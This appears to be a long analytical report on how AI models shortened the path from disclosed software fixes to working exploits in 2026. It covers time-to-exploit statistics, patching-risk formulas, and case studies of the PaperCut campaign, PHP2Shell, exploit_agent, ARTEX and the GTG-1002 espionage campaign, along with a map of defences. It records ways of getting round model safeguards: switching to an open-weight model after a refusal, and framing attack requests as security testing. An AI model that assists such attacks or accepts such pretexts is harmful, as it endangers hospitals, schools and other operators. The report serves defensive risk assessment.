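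Microsoft normally publishes its fixes and the notices about them together, on the second Tuesday of each month, so attackers can start work on an exploit the same day users can start installing the fix. A company that rolls out updates in stages could still have unprotected devices when a working attack is ready. On the schedule of Microsoft's own managed update service, Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before the first device received the fix.

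The notices include a forecast of how likely attackers are to exploit each flaw. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws "less likely" or "unlikely", and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. An administrator who delays fixing the low-rated flaws may therefore be relying on a forecast based on what human attackers can do. But triggering a flaw is easier than exploiting it, and Xiao and colleagues mention a full exploit for only one of the flaws rated "unlikely".

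### What the test left out

Anthropic tested its own models, chose the tasks, and benefits when customers think its best model is exceptional. The scoring limits how much this could distort the results, because an exploit counted only if it worked on the old version and failed on the new one. In a later test by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 also wrote Firefox exploits from fixes, so the basic finding is unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's methods.

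The researchers switched off the public models' safeguards, so the older models' results are a better guide to what someone could do with stolen weights or an equally capable open-weight model than to what an ordinary customer could do.

The Firefox exploits also worked only against the JavaScript engine, which the researchers ran by itself to make checking easier. Attacking the complete browser often requires further flaws. The Windows exploits require access to an account on the computer, so the attacker must first get that access some other way.

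Xiao and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they say that one person can now do this work for a few thousand dollars and with "no specialized expertise". Experienced security researchers built the software around the models and prepared the files, and nobody gave the same task to novices. The study also did not time human experts on these fixes, so it doesn't show how much faster the model was. Comparing one hour with WannaCry's 59 days would exaggerate the change, because the 59 days include a worldwide campaign.

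### What time-to-exploit figures count

Records of real attacks could fill some of these gaps. Researchers summarise them as time-to-exploit, the time from public disclosure of a flaw to its first observed use in an attack. The best-known figures use different starting points and cover different sets of flaws, and one frequently cited analysis measures something else.

| Source | What it measures | Recent result |
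|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, M-Trends 2026 | Average time from fix to first attack, zero-days included | −7 days |
| Zero Day Clock | Time from publication in a US flaw database to first recorded attack, zero-days included | Median of 0 days and mean of 2.4 for 2026, as of May |
| Google, September 2026 | Number of flaws under attack each month | 18 a month, of which 11 zero-days |

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) summarises Mandiant's 2025 investigations and calls the average of −7 days an estimate. He takes it to mean that attackers routinely exploit flaws before a fix exists. He adds that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches became the direct result of AI, so the negative average is not evidence of what AI models have done.

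The Zero Day Clock is a public website that tracks the same trend back to 2018. It includes only flaws with confirmed attacks, about 1.5 per cent of all published flaws, and groups them by the year in their identification number. To calculate the mean, it first drops the highest and lowest 5 per cent of values. These are some of the results in Zero Day Clock's *Methodology*:

| Year of flaw | Attacked on or before day of disclosure | Mean (days) | Median (days) | Number of flaws |
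|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19% | 830 | 771 | 273 |
| 2021 | 31% | 304 | 68 | 486 |
| 2024 | 48% | 53 | 0.5 | 620 |
| 2025 | 54% | 21 | 0 | 483 |
| 2026 | 68% | 2.4 | 0 | 44 |

Google's average for 2018 was 63 days, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The other estimate for that year, about two years, differs by a factor of 13, so the two can't be measuring the same thing. The apparent drop from two years to no time at all therefore can't be taken at face value.

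Much of the decline the Clock shows comes from how people kept records. One of the Clock's main sources, the US government's list of exploited flaws, began in November 2021, so a flaw that attackers used in 2018 could not be listed until three years later. The project corrects for this by using the date when exploit code appeared, but that date is not always available and marks a different event from an attack.

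Figures for recent years have the opposite problem, because slow attacks on new flaws have not happened yet. As an invented example, suppose that of every 100 flaws that attackers will eventually use, they attack 40 on the day of disclosure, 30 after 100 days and 30 after 800 days, and that this pattern never changes. The median delay is 100 days when measured after eight years but zero when measured after two months, because only the 40 immediate attacks have happened by then. Tom's Hardware noted in spring 2026 that all of that year's flaws on the Clock had been exploited within six weeks. The Clock's list covers only flaws with confirmed attacks, so a few months into the year it could hardly have included slower ones.

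Jericho (2026), in *Zero Day Clock*, a blog post named after the project, adds that the project's starting dates are often wrong. Public databases record when a flaw received an entry, which may be long after it became public. One flaw with a 1999 number had been public since 1983. If someone publishes a flaw on Monday, attackers use it on Wednesday and the database entry appears on Friday, the Clock counts the flaw as a zero-day. Jericho found that the project listed 320 zero-days for 2024, compared with 89 in VulnDB, the commercial database he works on. He has an interest in making free data look bad, but part of the difference may come from the Clock's rule of counting attacks on the day of disclosure as zero-days.

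This error may be growing. The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, says GitHub now takes three to four weeks to assign an identification number to a flaw, up from two or three days. Willison (2026) quotes him saying he now publishes fixes before the number arrives. Any attack in those weeks would count as happening before disclosure, although the fix was already public. If other projects have the same delays, the measured time from disclosure to attack will shrink even if attackers are no faster.

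### What Google's count adds

The third set of figures, from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), counts flaws instead of days. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google recorded 141 exploited flaws between January and August 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average of zero-days rose from eight to 11. Subtracting these from the monthly totals of about 10.5 and 18 gives roughly 2.5 N-days a month in 2025 and seven in 2026.

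By this count, the share of exploited flaws that were zero-days fell from 76 per cent in 2025 to about 61 per cent in 2026. In the Clock's data, it rose from 54 to 68 per cent. At least one of these trends must come from the choice of data, and the Clock's is less reliable because its 2026 figure is based on 44 flaws.

Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to use AI to study fixes than to look for new flaws. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports Google's warning that a single campaign can move the monthly numbers, because attackers used only 0.23 per cent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) notes that the number of zero-days jumped to 22 in August. If that continues, the emphasis on N-days will look premature. The count also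 excludes undetected zero-days.

N-day attacks can become more common without becoming faster. A group could attack three times as many flaws and still take as long over each one. That would reconcile Google's count with Lbath and colleagues' finding that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed.

### Why an average can be negative

A zero-day counts as a negative number of days in the calculation, because the attack came before disclosure. In another invented example, attackers used four of ten flaws 60 days before the fix, and the other six 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 days after it.

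Mean = (4 × −60 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 + 30 + 40) / 10 = −10 days

Nobody attacked the six N-days within ten days of their fixes, and the median time to attack for those six was 22.5 days. The average of −10 therefore does not measure how long an administrator has to install a fix. If the zero-day attacks had begun 90 days before the fixes instead of 60, the average would fall to −22 even if the N-day times stayed the same.

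A negative mean does not show that most of the flaws were zero-days, although Geenens (2026) writes in *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* that it does. In the example, only four of ten were. A mean that leaves out the extremes can also turn negative without most flaws being exploited before disclosure, contrary to what StackHawk (2026), a security vendor, argues. With 100 flaws in the same proportions, removing the five highest and five lowest values still leaves a mean of −10.

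A zero-day can also become an N-day. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the July 2025 fix, and three more did so after it. Installing the fix promptly could have stopped the later groups. In a dataset that records only the first attack on each flaw, this one appears to have been patched too late.

StackHawk quotes a more useful statistic from an earlier Google analysis, which excludes zero-days and covers only flaws that attackers first used after the fix. Attackers used 12 per cent of these flaws within a day of the fix, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month. Many N-day attacks were therefore already fast, but defenders had more than a month to patch almost half of the flaws.

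### The chance of an attack before the fix is installed

Two curves determine how dangerous these times are. Let f(t) be the probability density of the time when an attack reaches a given system, counted in days from the fix, and u(t) the share of systems still without the fix on day t. If the two are independent, the chance that an attack reaches a system before the fix does is:

P = ∫ f(t) u(t) dt, from t = 0 onwards

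For each day, the integral multiplies the chance of an attack on that day by the chance that the system is still vulnerable, then adds up the results. P is a probability, whereas the expected exposure is a number of days.

If half of the remaining systems install the fix every 30 days, the share still open after t days is u(t) = 0.5^(t/30). About 98 per cent of systems are then open on day 1, about 85 per cent on day 7, and half on day 30. An attacker who needs a day instead of a month can therefore break into roughly twice as many systems. Cutting the time from a day to an hour adds almost nothing, because nearly all the systems are still open after a day.

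Attack times vary, so a single day is too simple. If they follow an exponential distribution with a mean of m days, and the patching half-life is h days, the integral becomes:

P = h / (h + 0.693m)

| Average time to attack | Half-life of 30 days | Half-life of 10 days | Half-life of 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 59% | 32% | 13% |
| 7 days | 86% | 67% | 38% |
| 1 day | 98% | 94% | 81% |

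Cutting the half-life from 30 days to three lowers the chance from 59 to 13 per cent if attacks take a month on average, but only from 98 to 81 per cent if they take a day. A hospital facing such fast attacks would need protection that works on an unpatched computer, such as blocking outside access to it. The table assumes that every system is eventually attacked. If attackers reach only one system in ten, every figure falls to a tenth of its value.

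Google's older figures for N-days give a rough idea of how much attackers could still gain by attacking sooner. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems were patched every 30 days, an average of about 40 to 74 per cent of systems would still have been vulnerable at the time of the first attack. The estimate is a range because the figures specify only the day, week or month of that attack. If attackers had exploited every flaw on day 1, the average would have been 98 per cent. But these percentages are for the first attack anywhere, and most systems are first attacked later, if at all.

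The smooth curve for u(t) is also too optimistic when users have no fix to install yet. The developers of the Linux kernel repaired the four-line flaw in mid-October 2026, but the makers of Ubuntu and Red Hat, two widely used versions of Linux, were still working on their own fixes on 31 October. If every system stays open for 15 days and the 30-day half-life starts only then, 71 per cent of systems are still open on day 30, instead of 50 per cent.

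The two curves are not fully independent. An early attack can speed up the defence, which lowers the risk. But organisations that patch slowly may also be more likely to leave old systems connected to the internet, where attackers find them first, and this would raise the risk above what the formula gives. An assessor can allow for this by calculating P separately for well-run and badly run systems.

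### When a rumour is enough

All these calculations measure time from the fix. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, reported a case in which the count should have started earlier. According to Willison, Madhavapeddy's website received probes for a newly reported type of flaw within about ten minutes of the fix going up for public discussion. Madhavapeddy concluded that automated programs were watching public code. He had been used to such probes taking a few days, so it had been reasonable to release a fix within a week or two.

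Madhavapeddy then tried the search himself. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his AI agents found the flaw when told only "roughly what it was about". He could have used it well before the public fix. Anthropic's Claude Fable refused the task, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model.

OCaml's security notice *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026), which appears to describe this flaw, records a private report on 11 August, a public fix on 14 August and a release containing the fix on 20 August. Someone who heard the rumour on the first day would have had nine days before users could install the release, while someone who waited for the public fix would have had six.

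This is one case, and the evidence has gaps. Automated scanners test websites for common flaws all the time, so the probes may have had nothing to do with the fix. Madhavapeddy also knew the code and knew the rumour was true. One Hacker News reader wondered how often a model would find a flaw after hearing an invented rumour. If it often did, the real rumour would have added little beyond a reason to look. Madhavapeddy could test this by giving his agents false rumours about similar programs and comparing the results. Another reader pointed out that attackers have always worked from overheard hints, and thought AI had mainly increased the number of people who can do it.

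The case matters most for embargoes, in which everyone who knows about a flaw keeps quiet until a fix is ready. Embargoes used to work despite small leaks, because a vague description was of little use to anyone but an expert with time to spare. If a vague description is now enough to build an attack, an embargo may fail as soon as one participant mentions which program is affected. A leak becomes more likely the longer the embargo lasts and the more people know about the flaw, and those who need to know include the finder, the maintainers and sometimes large users.

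Embargoes on larger projects have also broken. On 17 November 2026, the research firm Calif published details of a Java flaw early because they had leaked. The same had happened a month earlier with its PHP flaw, PHP2Shell. Hackaday reports that Oracle and the OpenJDK project released fixes for Java that afternoon. They could do this because the work was nearly finished. A leak in the first days of the embargo would have left users without a fix, and even when a fix is prompt, companies have to install it on every copy of Java they run.

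Maintainers could shorten embargoes by releasing each fix as soon as it is ready, but they are short of time. The rclone project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, and its maintainer says about three-quarters contained something worth looking at. Madhavapeddy's proposals, as a reader of Schneier's blog summarises them, include preparing fixes in private, releasing updates continuously and having network services block attacks before users have updated. Fewer people can spot mistakes in a fix prepared in private, and an update released within minutes may break programs that depend on it. Blocking attacks on the network avoids both problems, but the filter has to recognise the attack, and publishing its rules gives attackers a hint about the flaw.

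## What attackers did with disclosed flaws in 2026

Laboratory tests omit some of the factors that decide whether an attack succeeds. An attacker may start late, lose interest after breaking in, or run into an unexpected firewall. Investigators of several attacks in 2026 published enough detail to show when such events happened, in one case to the second.

### PaperCut

PaperCut makes print-management software for organisations, many of them schools and universities. At 9:42 a.m. Australian time on 27 August, a customer in education reported that its server seemed to have been compromised (PaperCut, 2026). PaperCut warned all its customers that day and urged them to let only trusted addresses reach the software. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports that an attacker was already using two zero-days, flaws unknown to the company,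 to install remote-access programs on customers' servers. The first warning contained few technical details, according to Rapid7's *PaperCut NG/MF Critical Zero-Day Exploited in the Wild* (2026), so it gave other attackers little to work from.

A second attacker, probably a Russian speaker, exploited the same flaws after they were disclosed. GreyNoise (2026), a security company that runs decoy systems to record attacks, reconstructed his work. GreyNoise had tracked one of his servers since early July, when he was using it to attack other companies' equipment, so he was not a beginner.

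| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut warns its customers |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The second attacker downloads the warning and the software from before and after the fix |
| 31 August, 15:54 | His agents compare the two versions and develop exploits |
| 31 August, 16:35 | He builds a practice network |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in at a real target, in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full administrative control of that target's network |
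| 1 September, 08:30 | The main campaign starts and breaks into 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The first break-in came between four and five days after the warning, but the attacker had worked on it for less than four hours, about 4 per cent of that time. The formula Ta = Tc + Tb leaves out the time before an attacker starts, which was most of Ta in this case. If AI had halved his working time again, it would have saved him less than two hours, while starting earlier could have saved him days. He may have had to wait for the fix, although Hindustan Times reports that security researchers using AI had working attacks within a day of the disclosure.

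The attacker in this case ran hundreds of agents through Codex, OpenAI's harness, using a DeepSeek model. The security company Blackpoint Cyber found his working files on an exposed server. Its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes notes in which the agents recorded finished work, obstacles, failed attempts and what to try next. Blackpoint's researchers, quoted by SC Media, say the project kept its context as it moved from studying the flaws to running the campaign. A person still supervised the work. The files record interruptions by the user, and GreyNoise's timeline includes a request from the system for permission to continue at 16:04. The files show what AI did but not how much time it saved, because nobody knows how long the attacker would have needed without it.

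GreyNoise counted at least 440 compromised installations at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. The attacker collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 installations and deeper system secrets from 147, but gained full control of the network at only 12 organisations. Eight of the 440 installations belonged to health or social care organisations, and he did not gain full control of any of their networks.

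The other 383 organisations didn't necessarily have good defences, since the attacker left many victims alone after the first break-in, sometimes for days. Where he did gain full control, it took between five and 144 minutes. GreyNoise says a firewall from the internet company Cloudflare stopped at least one attempt, but doesn't report how many networks he tried and failed to take over. It also doesn't know whether he planned to steal data, demand ransoms or pass his access to somebody else.

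The agents also did not follow his list of 28 countries to avoid, which started with Russia and China. GreyNoise's country figures show 20 compromised installations in the listed countries. A criminal who avoids certain countries to stay out of trouble with their police would see this as a serious fault.

### PHP2Shell

PHP2Shell is the nickname for two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws let an outsider run commands on a web server without a password. In October attackers started exploiting them before the fix was out and made far more attempts, but seem to have achieved much less.

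In 2024 a developer working for the PHP Foundation, which supports the language, noticed signs of one of the flaws in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？* (2026), the team knew of no way to attack it, gave clearer problems priority and couldn't agree on a repair. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* quotes Sagi Tzadik, of the security company Wiz, who said that an attacker could not have used the bug, "at least, not a human one."

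The research firm Calif began an audit of PHP on 30 July 2026 and reported a working attack 12 days later. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying flaw that day, and Wiz reported another way to exploit it on 24 August. @IT reports that the investigators used Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Daybreak Red. Daniel Card, a security consultant quoted in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, says that a human still decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004. So AI probably shortened the time from suspecting a flaw to having a working attack, but the researchers did this work to get the flaws fixed.

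The table shows what happened between the private report and the fix. The times on 20 and 21 October come mostly from *PHP2Shell*, an analysis by Fastly, a company that filters web traffic.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | Calif reports a working attack privately |
| 17 October | One of Amazon's decoy systems records an attempted attack |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' identification numbers spread online |
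| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its attack by mistake |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly records the first request from a tool named after the flaws |
| 21 October, 07:41 | The software supplier Chainguard publishes packages containing the fix |
| 21 October, 14:00 | Planned release of the fix, moved forward by a day |

Amazon could not tell how the attacker of 17 October knew about the flaws. TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (2026) quotes Amazon as saying that the attempt came through an anonymising network, which suggests a real attacker. Someone may have leaked the flaws during the 71 days between Calif's report and the fix. But three groups of researchers had found the same weakness within two weeks in August, so an attacker with a good AI model could have found it too. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* (2026)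 reports that, according to the head of the PHP Foundation, nobody had reported exploitation before the fix. That fits Amazon's finding if the attempt on the decoy failed.

Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026) reports that the PHP Foundation blamed Chainguard for giving attackers a fix to study before most users could install one. Chainguard's early packages may have helped some attackers, but they cannot have started the rush, because Fastly had seen the first tool almost four hours earlier.

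Attempts to exploit a PHP flaw rose from thousands in the ten hours before its disclosure to hundreds of thousands within two hours after, and then to millions, according to Cloudflare's chief executive, quoted in The Straits Times' *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure*. By contrast, about three weeks after the fix, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly on firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet.

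Counts of attempts are a poor measure of danger. About a third of the traffic Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws carried labels identifying it as defensive, and those requests were mostly harmless checks. Defenders also shared descriptions of what an attack looked like, but in the hour Fastly examined, more than 98 per cent of the requests matching two of them came from an unrelated campaign. Fastly could not tell whether anyone had used AI to write the attack tools.

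Exploiting the flaws was also difficult. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security told TechRadar that an attacker has to get past a protection that randomly rearranges a program's memory, and that most public exploits did not work reliably. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online, and that defenders had to check each one. Even so, Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reports that by 23 October the security company VulnCheck had an exploit that got past the memory protection. On that day, 34.4 million installations were still vulnerable.

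Attackers had plenty of targets, and a skilled team needed only two days to build an attack. Few break-ins are known, probably because either few attackers had that skill or those who did were hard to detect. Fastly points out that a successful attack and a failed one can look the same from outside the server.

Much of the visible disruption came from precautions. The Vanguard USA reports that 32 British government services went offline, mostly while staff installed updates. The Japanese bank Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some internet services. An assessor who counts only break-ins would miss this disruption, which a disclosed flaw can cause even if no attack succeeds.

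A WordPress flaw fixed on 17 July suggests how quickly attacks can follow a fix when they are easier to build. According to the security company Securonix, a researcher used AI to find the flaw in about ten hours for roughly $25. Two other teams rebuilt the attack during the weekend after the fix. Others used AI to compare the old and new code and published exploits before most administrators had updated. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) dates the first attack activity to within hours of the fix. Another company's decoy systems recorded attackers creating administrator accounts more than 100 times.

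PHP2Shell was one of a series of serious disclosures that became known as "Black October". The Linux kernel flaw with the four-line fix and the 948 kernel exploits from OpenAI's system date from the same month. Intruders also took over refrigeration controllers at about 700 French supermarkets that month and spoiled food by setting some to extreme temperatures. This attack caused the clearest physical damage of the month, but it has no known connection to AI. Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World's Cyber Defense Window* reports that investigators have not confirmed how the intruders got in. Danfoss, which makes such controllers, told Hindustan Times that most of the systems that failed were older models that no longer received fixes.

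### exploit_agent

The PaperCut attacker took days to start work. A system that watches for fixes around the clock would avoid this delay, and on 16 November Google reported finding such a system.

The system, called exploit_agent, was on a server that its operator had left open to the internet. It used several language models, some running on the operator's own computers. It compared popular web applications before and after a security fix to look for the flaw, then wrote an exploit and ran it. Mynavi News' *Google、AIが人の手を借りずにサイバー攻撃を実行する事例を初確認* (2026) reports that Google had never seen a framework of this kind go from finding a flaw to attacking it without human help.

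The server also held data stolen from victims, along with scripts for guessing passwords, planting back doors and removing those left by rival attackers. Help Net Security mentions comments in Russian, including one describing exploit_agent as a "pilot". The records suggest that the operator was interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

There is strong evidence that someone built and used this system, but weak evidence that it worked well. Google has not said who ran it. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *exploit_agent* points out that Google also did not establish how many victims there were or whether exploit_agent had stolen the data on the server. The operator could have taken the data by hand. Eurasia Review adds that Google did not show that every exploit worked. The published accounts do not date the fixes the system studied or the attacks it launched, so nobody can calculate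 how quickly it turned a fix into a break-in.

The system also worked on flaws that already had fixes. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that, in September, Google had not yet seen AI exploit a zero-day against a real target without human help. The November finding does not change that.

### ARTEX

Attackers can get such a system ready-made. ARTEX is a free kit that uses language models to test networks for weaknesses. Its developer published it in July 2026 for authorised security testing, and attackers were using it by August. The developer removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a paid edition still circulate.

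On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, which the incident-response company Arete describes as a framework that turns plain-language instructions into attacks. According to Hindustan Times, the FBI found that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea attackers took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Another group used a cloud backup service to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts.

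The FBI also says that the kit lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex campaigns, but it did not compare novices with and without the kit. If the claim is right, ARTEX could help the hospital gang more than it would help a state unit. Researchers found more than 1,600 control panels on the internet, but this is not a count of attackers because some panels could belong to legitimate testers.

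ARTEX contains no model of its own. The attackers mostly connected it to cheap Chinese models, partly because these had no visible safeguards once a request was described as security testing. Other attackers steal access to models. Mandiant investigated cases in which intruders used a victim's cloud account to run AI, and Help Net Security reports charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. High prices may not deter attackers who use stolen accounts, because the victim is billed.

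Speed also has drawbacks for attackers. Google says that these kits generate traffic and leave traces in code that make them easier to detect, and that models sometimes produce targets that do not exist. The FBI also calls ARTEX noisy, but warns that it moves too fast for many defenders to organise a response.

### Comparison with 2025

In the espionage campaign GTG-1002, which Anthropic disclosed in autumn 2025, Chinese state-sponsored attackers told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. They targeted about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. The security company ZeroFox reports four successful intrusions.

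The PaperCut attacker reached a hundred times as many organisations as the spies did, but he accepted any that had the vulnerable software, while the spies wanted particular victims. AI may have saved the spies a great deal of labour, but they still had to find a way into each chosen network. The evidence on AI's role in the spying comes from Anthropic, which hosted the model and so had the records. OpenAI had no such records of the attack on PaperCut's customers, because the attacker used OpenAI's harness without its models.

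Mandiant judged in March 2026 that 2025 was not the year when breaches became the direct result of AI. That is compatible with GTG-1002, since one campaign with four victims is a small part of a year's breaches. By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) was describing "industrial-scale application" of AI by attackers, and its November report described the first unattended system. The November report also says that break-ins still rely on stolen passwords and unpatched systems. Attackers were therefore using familiar methods with less labour, but the cases cannot show what share of breaches in 2026 depended on AI.

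### What the tests had predicted

The PaperCut case supports the main prediction from Anthropic's tests, that AI can turn a fix into a working attack within hours. The attacker took four hours, compared with the one hour Mythos Preview needed for its first Firefox exploit, but his time included looking for targets and building a practice network. He also used a different model and probably had an easier task. Mynavi News describes one of the PaperCut flaws as a way around the login, which usually takes less work to exploit than a memory error in a browser.

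With PHP2Shell, many people who tried to exploit PHP failed to turn a known flaw into control of a server. This resembles part of Anthropic's results, in which Opus 4.8 failed to exploit most of the Firefox flaws. The PHP fix did not lead to mass break-ins within a day, so it would be wrong to assume that every serious fix does.

The attacks are weaker evidence about whether AI can take over a whole network. The PaperCut attacker needed at most 144 minutes to gain full control once inside, while GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15 hours in AISI's Zero Energy test. This might mean that many real networks are easier to take over than the simulation, as Peter Haigh suggested. But the comparison uses only the 12 networks where the attacker succeeded, and these were probably among the weakest. For a fair comparison, AISI would have to report its times for a random sample of real companies, and companies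 are unlikely to volunteer.

Tests of a single target also don't measure the effect of scale. The break-ins at 11 organisations in 26 seconds look like the volume uplift that Murray and colleagues describe. AI accounts for only part of that uplift, however, because an ordinary program can repeat a finished exploit against thousands of computers, as WannaCry did without a language model. AI probably contributed more before the campaign, when the agents built the exploit, and afterwards, when they dealt with failures.

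None of this contradicts Lbath and colleagues' finding that the time from disclosure to attack has barely changed. A delay of four days was already common for fast attackers. Help Net Security describes a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that one group exploited within four days of disclosure and five more groups exploited within a week. An AI agent had found the flaw, but Help Net Security's report gives no evidence that the attackers used AI. A dataset of dates will show no change if AI saves an attacker a week of work but he starts a week later.

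### Which attackers get caught

Investigators learned about the PaperCut campaign and exploit_agent partly because both operators left servers open to the internet. In another case, reported by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, an attacker's AI agent exposed its own files by starting a file server in its home directory. Attackers who protect their servers rarely leave such detailed evidence.

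Suppose 50 groups use AI in attacks (all figures here are invented). Ten are careless, and investigators have a 50 per cent chance of finding each one's files. The other 40 are careful, and the chance for each is 2 per cent. On average, investigators will find the files of five careless groups and 0.8 careful ones, so about 86 per cent of the cases they study will come from the careless fifth of attackers.

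This could make AI-assisted attacks look clumsier than they are, because the careful groups may also be better at breaking in. It could also make the attacks look more successful than they are, because an attacker whose agents fail everywhere leaves no victims to call in investigators, and security companies gain little attention by reporting failed attacks. Decoy systems have a similar bias, since they attract people who scan the whole internet but will usually miss a spy who sends one exploit to one ministry.

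The known cases are therefore good evidence that an attack is possible, but they don't reliably show how common such attacks are. In the PaperCut case, at least one attacker could go from a fix to a break-in within four hours, so assessors should plan for others who can do the same. To estimate how many such attackers there are, investigators would have to sample all break-ins at random and check each for signs of AI. Even then, they would often find only the victim's logs, which may look the same whether a person or a model wrote the exploit.

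## Mapping the defences that software safety depends on

Mozilla can fix a flaw in Firefox within days, but a hospital that uses Firefox remains open to attack until someone there installs the fix. Several other parties stand between Mozilla and the hospital, and neither the hospital nor the AI developer controls them. Together, these parties make up the defensive infrastructure, which an assessor needs to map to see which part is likely to fail first.

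### How to draw the map

To map the defences, the assessor starts with one misuse pathway and lists everyone outside the AI developer who must act for the attack to fail. For each party, the assessor records what it does, how much work it can handle, how long it takes, who pays for it and what happens if it stops. The assessor then marks which parties depend on one another and which could stop the attack alone.

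That last step matters because a software fix protects the hospital only if a chain of people find the flaw, check it, repair it, release the repair, list it publicly, distribute it and install it. Suppose each of these seven steps happens in time in 90 per cent of cases (all figures here are invented). The chance that all seven do is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

Suppose the hospital also keeps patient records on a separate network, which stops 70 per cent of intruders whether or not the fix arrives. The attack succeeds only if both defences fail, and the chance of that is 0.52 × 0.30, or about 16 per cent. Making one of the seven steps perfect would lower this only to 14 per cent. The real chance is higher if both defences depend on the same people, for example if the same two administrators install the fixes and watch for intruders.

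| Link | What it does | Who usually pays | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | Looks for flaws | AI companies, software makers | Attackers may find the flaw first |
| Triage | Checks that a reported flaw is real and serious | The finder, or nobody | Maintainers must sort real reports from false ones |
| Maintainer | Writes the fix | An employer, donors, or nobody | The flaw stays open everywhere |
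| Release | Puts the fix into a version users can install | The software maker or project | Attackers may see the fix before users can install it |
| Public catalogues | Number and describe the flaw | The US government | Operators may not know they need the fix |
| Distributor | Adapts the fix to its own packages | Customers, donors | Its users wait although a fix exists |
| Operator | Installs the fix | The operator | Attackers can use the published fix as a guide |
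| Detection and response | Notice an intruder and shut him out | The operator | The intruder keeps his access |

### Capacity and time at each link

Finding flaws used to be the slow part of securing software. Progress is now limited by how quickly people can verify, report and fix the flaws AI finds, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a 22 May progress report on the programme that gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview.

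Triage takes skilled people. Anthropic or one of six outside security firms reproduces each flaw, reassesses its severity, looks for an existing fix and writes a detailed report for the maintainers, the programmers who look after the software. By 8 October people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

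Maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found. This average includes only flaws that had already been fixed. Most reports were still open when Anthropic published it, and the remaining flaws will take longer to fix. Releases are also getting bigger. One from Palo Alto Networks, a security company, contained over five times as many fixes as usual.

Once a fix is out, operators need to recognise the flaw it repairs. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue gives each flaw a number, and the US National Vulnerability Database, run by NIST, adds details such as severity and affected versions. Security scanners rely on these entries to find computers that lack a fix. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 93,450 new CVE entries by 9 November, or about 300 a day.

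The US government funds both the CVE catalogue and NIST's database. In April 2025 it extended the contract for running the catalogue by 11 months, just before the contract was due to expire. The catalogue is still running now that the extension has ended, but software makers worldwide still depend on one government's budget. NIST's database fell behind in early 2024, leaving thousands of new entries without severity ratings.

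Attackers can also exploit a flaw before it is publicly described. ITPro's *Hackers are exploiting flaws faster than companies can disclose them* describes a flaw in a network device made by Lantronix. The company had already released a fix, but operators who were waiting for a detailed public report had no reason to install it quickly. Someone attacked a decoy device two weeks before researchers published their report on the flaw. The researchers think the attacker may have worked backwards from the fix.

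Distributors such as Ubuntu and Red Hat then prepare their own versions of a fix. For the four-line Linux flaw, they were still doing this about two weeks after the original repair. Each additional party makes it harder to agree on a disclosure date and keep the flaw secret until then. Katie Moussouris (2026), who runs the consultancy Luta Security, expects many more multi-party disclosures because AI-assisted finders are auditing the same basic code.

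The median time organisations take to install a fix has reportedly risen from 32 to 43 days. If the same share of unpatched computers gets the fix each day, 62 per cent of all affected computers are still vulnerable after 30 days, up from 52 per cent. The slowdown makes little difference against attackers who need only a day.

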